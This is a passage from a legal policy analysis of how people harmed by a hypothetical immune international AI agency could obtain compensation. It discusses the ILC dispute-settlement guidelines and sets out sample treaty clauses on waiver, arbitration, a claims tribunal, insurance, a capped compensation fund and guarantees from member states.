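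Guideline 11 requires the alternative to be effective. An office whose findings the agency routinely ignored, as the UN mission in Kosovo ignored those of the Human Rights Advisory Panel, should fail this test, though one whose advice the agency nearly always took might pass. A new ombudsperson would have no record, so claimants could not know in advance whether the agency would follow the office's advice. Guidelines 8 to 12 do not set up a body to decide whether an organization's procedures are good enough.

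The drafting committee did not want to suggest that organizations must waive immunity or accept the jurisdiction of national courts. "Judicial settlement" can also mean settlement by an international court. Fife gave the example of the Community Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States, which can hear some contract and injury claims by private parties.

Some earlier recommendations, which Reinisch collected, went further. In 1977 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, recommended that if a contract had no settlement clause and the parties could not settle a dispute, the organization should either waive its immunity or agree to arbitration. In 2018 the legal committee of the Organization of American States recommended arbitration, waiver and enough insurance to cover possible damage. The institute first called for judicial or arbitral remedies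 in 1957, and the Haitians still had none more than fifty years later. Another set of recommendations is therefore unlikely to change much unless states write them into treaties.

### Fair procedure

Guideline 12 requires means of settlement "of an adjudicatory character", such as courts, arbitrators and administrative tribunals, to be independent and impartial and to follow due process. Reinisch explains independence mainly as freedom from political interference and from close ties to either side, and impartiality as a lack of bias. Due process includes a chance to answer the other side, equal treatment over deadlines and documents, and a reasoned decision within a reasonable time.

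Oyarzábal wanted to add accessibility to the list, because cost, language or distance can prevent people from using rights they formally have. The drafting committee left the list unchanged. An impartial tribunal in Geneva that worked only in English could therefore satisfy the text of guideline 12 yet be useless to the villagers. They would have to rely on the weaker wording on disparity in guideline 8, or argue under guideline 11 that the tribunal was not effective.

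An agency could also try to keep its procedure outside guideline 12 by having three of its officials review claims and recommend payments, much like the boards that handle accidents for UN peacekeeping missions. It could then say that the officials were not adjudicating. Fife said that the commentary would identify basic safeguards for all types of procedure. If those safeguards included independence from the agency, it would gain much less by avoiding guideline 12.

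### Governments' reactions and the second reading

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, was due to consider the Commission's report in autumn 2026. The UN published its summaries of the previous two debates the February after each one, so an official account of this debate will probably not appear until early 2027. Reinisch and Oyarzábal quote earlier comments that show where governments are likely to disagree.

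In 2024 Guatemala said that immunity must never be a reason to set aside access to justice or due process. Colombia and Malaysia asked for a balance between immunity and these rights. Chile had told the Commission that the vast majority of organizations have no mechanism for settling disputes with private parties.

Arbitration is more contentious. When the Commission singled out arbitration and courts in its guidelines on disputes with states, the Nordic countries, China, Argentina, Bulgaria and Colombia all expressed doubts. China said this could seem to encourage organizations to choose those means. That suggests China may not press the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hosts, to accept arbitration. Austria said that private parties and organizations hardly ever arbitrate because it costs so much, and the UN's trade and development body called arbitration "very costly and time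 consuming". The Netherlands said, however, that arbitration or a court might serve a private party better than consultations with a more powerful organization.

After governments and organizations comment, the Commission will revise the guidelines on second reading. In early 2025 Reinisch expected that to happen in 2027. The first reading came a year later than he had planned, after a shortened session in 2025, so the second may be delayed until 2028. The verbs could still change, since members argued over them again during the final editing of the text.

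### What the guidelines would ask of an AI agency

An AI agency that followed the guidelines would need a way to settle disputes with each of the six claimants, including those who complained about a regulatory decision. It would need an independent tribunal or arbitrator for cases it sent to adjudication, and it would have to allow for the difference between a large shipping company and a village. It could still keep its immunity in every national court.

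The agency would choose the procedures. It would probably follow existing practice and offer the customer arbitration and the evaluator a staff tribunal. It might send the villagers and the patients to a complaint mechanism like those at the World Bank Group, and the listed developer to an ombudsperson. Neither kind of office could order compensation. The claimants would have to show that the procedure they were offered was ineffective, but they might have no forum in which to do so.

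The guidelines also cover only how to settle a claim, not what the agency owes, how carefully it must test a model or whether it may cap the damages it pays. If the agency's treaty copied the chemical weapons inspectorate's exclusion of liability, the inspected developer could get a fair hearing before arbitrators and still receive no damages.

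## What the cases share and how an AI agency's treaty could close the gaps

The table assumes an AI agency with ordinary treaty immunities and the kinds of complaint body that existing organizations offer.

| Claimant | Is a court open? | Who else can hear the claim? | Can that body order payment? | Who would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Customer | Only under a waiver or a commercial exception, as in the United States | An arbitrator, if the contract provides for one | Yes | The agency |
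| (b) Villagers | Yes, against the local builder | A complaint office | No | The builder, or the agency if it chooses to |
| (c) Patients | Perhaps against the clinics | A claims board, if the agency accepts that the claim is a private-law one | Usually it can only recommend payment | Possibly nobody |
| (d) Evaluator | Rarely, and mostly in Europe | A staff tribunal, or an arbitrator for a contractor | Yes | The agency |
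| (e) Listed developer | Only against a government that enforces the list | An ombudsperson | No, but it can often get the name removed | Nobody |
| (f) Inspected developer | Against its own government, if national law allows | A confidentiality commission, if a government brings the case | No | Its own government, or nobody |

### What separates the better outcomes from the worse

The customer and the evaluator have the best remedies, and they are the two people the agency has to persuade to sign a contract. It would find it harder to hire staff without a staff tribunal and to sell its services without an arbitration clause. It needs nothing from the villagers or the patients, and the two developers have no choice about dealing with it. Unless its treaty requires more, an agency will tend to create remedies for people with bargaining power, so treaty clauses matter most to everyone else.

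Naming a claims body in the treaty helps claimants only if someone then sets it up. The UN has promised standing claims commissions for decades without creating one, and Reinisch cites a suggestion that it prefers to keep control over what it pays. According to Reinisch, the African Union made a similar promise in its 2007 agreement with Somalia and seems never to have kept it either.

The independence of the body that decides claims matters more as the claims get larger. A board of UN staff can settle a road accident fairly, but it is unlikely to recommend a payment that would use up a year's budget. Similarly, IFC's board overruled its own watchdog on Cambodian microfinance, where a finding of fault could have encouraged many more claims.

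The organization must set aside money for claims, because a rule that decisions take effect by default, like the one for names on the Security Council's sanctions list, does not by itself get claimants paid. The trust funds for Haiti and Kosovo stayed almost empty.

Outside pressure is the hardest of these conditions to write into a treaty, but a treaty could allow for the kind that worked in *Kadi* by leaving enforcement to national authorities whose actions national courts can review.

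These conditions often occur together, so the cases can't show which matters most. Organizations may also create strong tribunals mainly where they expect claims to be small. A treaty that provided only one of the conditions would probably disappoint claimants.

### Opening the courts to customers

The sample clauses here are illustrations with invented amounts, and a real treaty would need longer ones.

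> The Agency waives its immunity from suit for claims that arise from its contracts or from services it supplies for payment. The courts of the country named in the contract may hear these claims. A claimant may enforce a final judgment only against the Agency's commercial revenue.

Some organizations can already make such promises. The IMF's charter allows it to waive immunity in a contract, and courts have held other organizations to similar terms. Reinisch describes a Nigerian case in which the African Reinsurance Corporation had agreed in a building contract that a Lagos court could hear disputes. When it later claimed immunity, Nigeria's Supreme Court called this "very ridiculous and unethical".

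The treaty's drafters would have to avoid the General Convention's wording, which allows the UN to waive immunity only "in any particular case". UN lawyers concluded in 1976 that the founders had not meant to let the UN waive immunity by contract for future disputes. An agency that copied the phrase could accept a court's jurisdiction when it signed a contract and later argue that it had no power to do so.

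The agency would have to pay for lawyers in several countries and for occasional judgments against it. Governments would object that the clause invites the interference immunity is meant to prevent, since a state-owned company could buy the service just to sue. But such a suit could reach only the agency's commercial income, and the inspectors' notes and the servers would stay protected.

The patients could not use this clause, because the agency gave their clinics the model for free. Deleting "for payment" would not be enough, because the patients have no contract that names a court. A clause that let them sue in their own countries would expose the agency to lawsuits in every country where a clinic used the model.

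### Arbitration that the agency cannot refuse

> If the Agency and a private party have not settled a dispute within six months, either may take it to binding arbitration, whether or not they have a contract. If the Agency fails to appoint an arbitrator, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration shall appoint one. The Agency shall pay the arbitrators' fees for claims below $100,000.

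Austria's 2007 headquarters agreement with the Energy Community, which extends European energy rules to neighboring countries, gives a similar role to the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. A single arbitrator settles any dispute between the organization and a private party, but may not interpret the founding treaty. If an AI agency copied that exception, it could try to block the listed developer's claim by arguing that the claim depended on interpreting the agency's treaty.

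The rule on appointments exists because organizations sometimes stall. UNESCO once refused to name an arbitrator in a contractor's case until French courts ordered it to, and the contractor reportedly won two million francs.

Contract disputes should produce a manageable number of cases. Reinisch cites an estimate by the UN's top lawyer that suppliers began about 40 arbitrations against the UN between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. About a quarter led to an award, and the parties settled the rest. People without contracts seldom reach arbitration, although the UN offers it to people injured at its New York headquarters.

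Arbitration suits the patients less well because thousands of separate cases would be slow and expensive. It is also usually confidential, so one patient might never learn what another had proved. Henquet adds that national courts supervise ordinary arbitration, which gives them another way to interfere with an organization.

### A standing claims tribunal

> A Claims Tribunal shall decide claims from any person harmed by the Agency's acts or omissions. The Tribunal alone shall decide which claims fall within its jurisdiction. The Agency may not release a model, list a company or begin an inspection until the Tribunal's judges have taken office.

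Henquet has designed a body of this kind for the UN. It would try mediation first and then offer arbitration with a right of appeal, under rules that exclude national courts. The Permanent Court of Arbitration would administer it, and other organizations could join. It could also decide which claims belong to private law, which would have removed the obstacle that stopped the Haitians. But the General Assembly, whose member governments would pay the awards, would select the arbitrators.

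Henquet's plan would initially exclude regulatory disputes, including the listed developer's. The sample clause covers them, as the 2026 guidelines recommend. The European Union offers a precedent, because its courts can award damages against it for unlawful public acts. In 2014 they awarded the Iranian company Safa Nicu Sepahan €50,000 for the harm to its reputation after the EU wrongly put it on a sanctions list. It had asked for several million euros.

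A tribunal needs judges and a registry even in years with few cases, though sharing one with other organizations would reduce the cost. More seriously, a government could paralyse the tribunal by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Under the sample clause, blocking appointments could also stop the agency from starting work. The treaty would therefore need to have an outside official fill any vacancy that the members left open for more than, say, 90 days.

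### Liability insurance

> The Agency shall hold insurance of at least $50 million per incident for death, injury and damage to property. An injured person may claim directly from the insurer, which may not rely on the Agency's immunity.

In February 1946 the General Assembly instructed the Secretary-General to make sure official UN cars were insured against injuries to other people, because accidents involving drivers with immunity were causing trouble. The World Health Organization appears to insure itself against tort claims (claims for injury or damage outside a contract). In 2021 it also set up a compensation program for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious reactions to Covid vaccines from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. A company owned by the insurer Chubb handled the claims. Applicants did not have to prove fault, but those who accepted payment gave up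 the right to sue.

A program like that would suit the patients, who would struggle to show how an AI model came to recommend the wrong dose. Ordinary liability insurance would help them less, because the insurer pays only if the agency owes the money. If the treaty excluded liability, as the chemical weapons inspectorate's rules do for leaks, the policy would pay nothing.

Premiums might also be high, since insurers have little data on how much harm a widely used medical model could cause. Some insurers have already begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. An agency could probably insure its vehicles and buildings easily, but its models only up to a modest limit.

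### A compensation fund with caps

> The Agency shall pay 2 per cent of its annual income into a Compensation Fund until the Fund holds $100 million, and shall refill it after any payment. Compensation may not exceed $200,000 per person. If the Fund and the insurance cannot cover every claim from an incident, the Tribunal shall divide the money fairly.

*Improving International Organization Accountability* (Zunshine, 2020) proposed combining a reserved fund with a binding tribunal. The idea came from the 1998 settlement between 46 American states and the tobacco industry, which led to laws requiring tobacco companies to set money aside for future claims. The fund would pay only for the worst injuries, and claimants would have to try their national courts first. The villagers might therefore spend years suing the builder before they could apply, and then be rejected because dry wells were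 not a serious enough injury.

The compensation system for oil spills from tankers is a precedent that has already been used to pay many claims. A tanker's owner and insurer pay first, up to a limit. An intergovernmental fund, financed by levies on companies that receive oil by sea, then pays further compensation, up to a combined total of a little under $300 million. National courts can hear claims against this fund and enforce their judgments, which shows that states have been willing to create an organization that ordinary people can sue. But the money can run short. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each claim because it expected losses to far exceed its limit.

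Suppose the AI agency's medical model injures 9,700 patients, 400 of whom die. Losses total $290 million, but the per-person cap reduces the claims to $250 million. Insurance pays $50 million and the fund pays $100 million, which together cover 60 per cent of the capped claims.

| Group | Number | Loss per person | Claim after the cap | Payment if everyone receives 60 per cent | Payment if the first $20,000 comes in full |
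|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 400 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | About $97,700 |
| Patients with lasting injuries | 1,300 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | About $54,500 |
| Patients who were briefly ill | 8,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Each method distributes the same $150 million. Under equal percentages, the cap and then the shortage reduce what the families of the dead recover to 40 per cent of their loss. Paying the first $20,000 in full would help people with small claims, who may have no savings, but leave less for those with the worst injuries. The tribunal would also have to make its first payments before it knew how many people would claim.

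A lower cap would make the fund look adequate. Under the UN's limit of $50,000 per person, the claims would total $125 million and the agency could pay them all, but the patients and their families would bear the other $165 million. A treaty should allow for regular reviews of the cap, because inflation would otherwise gradually shift more of the loss to patients and families.

### Guarantees from member states

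> If the Agency has not paid a final award within six months, its members shall pay the balance in proportion to their contributions to its budget, up to $100 million per incident.

In the example, this guarantee would pay the remaining $100 million of the capped claims. A member that provided a fifth of the budget would owe $20 million.

Without such a clause, claimants can't count on holding the members liable. In the helicopter manufacturer Westland's claim against the Arab Organization for Industrialization, arbitrators held that the organization's four member states shared its liability. According to Reinisch, Swiss courts rejected that view because the organization was legally independent of its founders. The Institute of International Law reached a similar conclusion in 1995, after a study that began with Higgins' *Preliminary Exposé and Draft Questionnaire* (1995).

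States have previously agreed to share an organization's liability. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state can claim compensation from an organization's members if the organization has not paid within six months, and each member may have to pay the whole amount. Only states can bring such claims, but an AI treaty could open the same procedure to private parties.

If members had to guarantee the agency's debts, finance ministries would dislike the unpredictable bill, and some governments might refuse to join. A fixed limit and proportional shares would make the guarantee easier to accept, though claimants would not be paid in full if one large member defaulted. But the guarantee would give members a reason to ask about the agency's safety tests before a release.

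### A complaint panel whose findings take effect by default

> The Panel's findings take effect after 30 days unless three-quarters of the Council votes to reject them and publishes its reasons. The Panel may suspend a listing while it considers a complaint, unless the Agency shows a serious and immediate danger. The Panel may award compensation from the Fund.

The Security Council's Ombudsperson is the main precedent, though the Ombudsperson cannot suspend a listing or award money. Reinisch reports that development banks have also made their procedures for barring companies from contracts over corruption more independent and transparent, to varying degrees. Since 2010, five of these banks have enforced one another's bans, so a company barred unfairly by one can lose work from all five.

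This option would probably burden the agency least, because removing a name takes little effort. The villagers could also use the panel if the agency had rules on water for the panel to apply. But a mistaken removal might allow a reckless developer to buy chips before the Council could meet, which is why the sample clause has an exception for danger. The agency might claim that exception in every case. To discourage this, the panel should judge the evidence of danger for itself within a few days.

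### Losses too large for any fund

If an agency's model helped someone start a pandemic, the losses could reach trillions of dollars, and a $100 million fund would cover almost none of them. No realistic reform would solve this, since a private company would also go bankrupt and governments would have to care for the survivors whoever was at fault. Still, most mistakes would be much smaller, and a fund of that size could compensate 9,700 patients.

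Members of an AI agency could create a larger reserve by each promising to contribute after a serious accident. American nuclear operators make a similar promise covering accidents at any of their plants, so the industry can raise billions of dollars without setting all of it aside beforehand. The treaty should also settle who receives the limited money first, because governments would be likely to favor their own citizens after a disaster.

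Compensation would do little to prevent such a disaster. Member governments would pay the bill, so the agency might not change its behavior to avoid it. Rules on testing and release would therefore matter more.

### Rival powers and outside judges

The United States and China might refuse to let foreign arbitrators judge an AI agency, especially one that inspected their companies. China's doubts about arbitration and the American record at the World Trade Organization are discouraging.

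But hostile governments have accepted a tribunal before. In 1981 the United States and Iran, which had broken off diplomatic relations, agreed to a claims tribunal in The Hague as part of the deal that freed American hostages. Each government appoints three of the nine judges, and those six choose the other three. American companies with large claims could bring their own cases and collected their awards from an account funded with Iranian assets. The tribunal has ordered Iran to pay American claimants more than $2 billion.

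The United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, so Iran had a strong reason to agree. Future victims of an AI agency would have no such leverage. Negotiators would probably have to limit the tribunal to awarding money, so that it could not stop an inspection or order the release of secret files. Governments would probably find claims by customers and staff easy to accept. Claims over leaks and listings would be harder, and rival powers might allow no more than the default rule for a complaint panel.

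### Timid inspectors

Fear of a large claim could make inspectors timid, so the agency alone should pay damages, and inspectors should remain personally immune unless they acted dishonestly. The treaty could also exempt the agency from liability for ordinary mistakes. The EU pays damages for its public decisions only when it has committed a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. Under such a test, the agency would not be liable for a reasonable judgment made under pressure, but it would be liable for leaving a server open to the internet.

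Nuclear safeguards agreements have provided for damage claims between states and the IAEA since the 1970s, and there is no obvious sign that this has made inspectors timid. This is weak evidence, because there seem to be no large claims on the public record. Some caution would still be useful if it led an AI agency to test models on developers' premises instead of taking copies.

### How private developers compare

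Someone harmed by a private company's AI can usually sue the company for negligence or, in some cases, for a defective product. The claim may still fail, because the victim has to show what went wrong inside a system that few outsiders can examine. Several American proposals would change the rules, but none is law.

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors released an outline in November, and the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers and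 did not mention compensation for victims. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so liability to third parties would matter more to someone who was harmed.

The rule seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system better than it fits the six claimants. The shipping company is a customer, so it may not count as a third party. A court would also have to decide whether a medical model that gives bad advice to a clinic has acted "against" a patient.

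Another draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies in a bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Such provisions may not survive negotiation, since California dropped liability provisions from its 2025 safety law (Winshell, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025).

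If an immune agency took over work that a company would otherwise have done, some victims would lose a remedy. If a company had released the same medical model in the same countries, the patients could have sued it, at least in principle, but they could not sue the agency. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, they might still have no case, because a law that creates liability does not by itself remove an organization's immunity. If no company would have given these clinics a model, the patients have not lost the chance to sue, but they still need compensation.

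For the two developers, a national regulator is a better comparison. A company can often ask a court to review its own government's decision to list or inspect it. If governments transferred those powers to an agency without a tribunal, the company would lose that right to review unless national authorities still enforced the agency's decisions.

A private defendant is not always better, because it may be unable to pay. Intelsat, Forethought's model for an AI project, transferred its satellite business in 2001 to a private company that was in US bankruptcy court by 2020. An agency with a well-funded claims system might pay patients less than a court would award, but more reliably than an insolvent developer would.

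A treaty could try to preserve the remedies that people would otherwise have:

> If a private company would owe compensation for the same conduct under the law of the place of injury, the Agency shall owe at least as much, subject to the limits on the Fund. No contractor may rely on the Agency's immunity.

The agency's lawyers would object that it would have to follow the liability law of every country where people used its models, but companies that sell software worldwide already deal with much the same problem. The last sentence would matter most if the agency hired a large AI company to build its models, because a patient could then sue that company for any loss above the cap.
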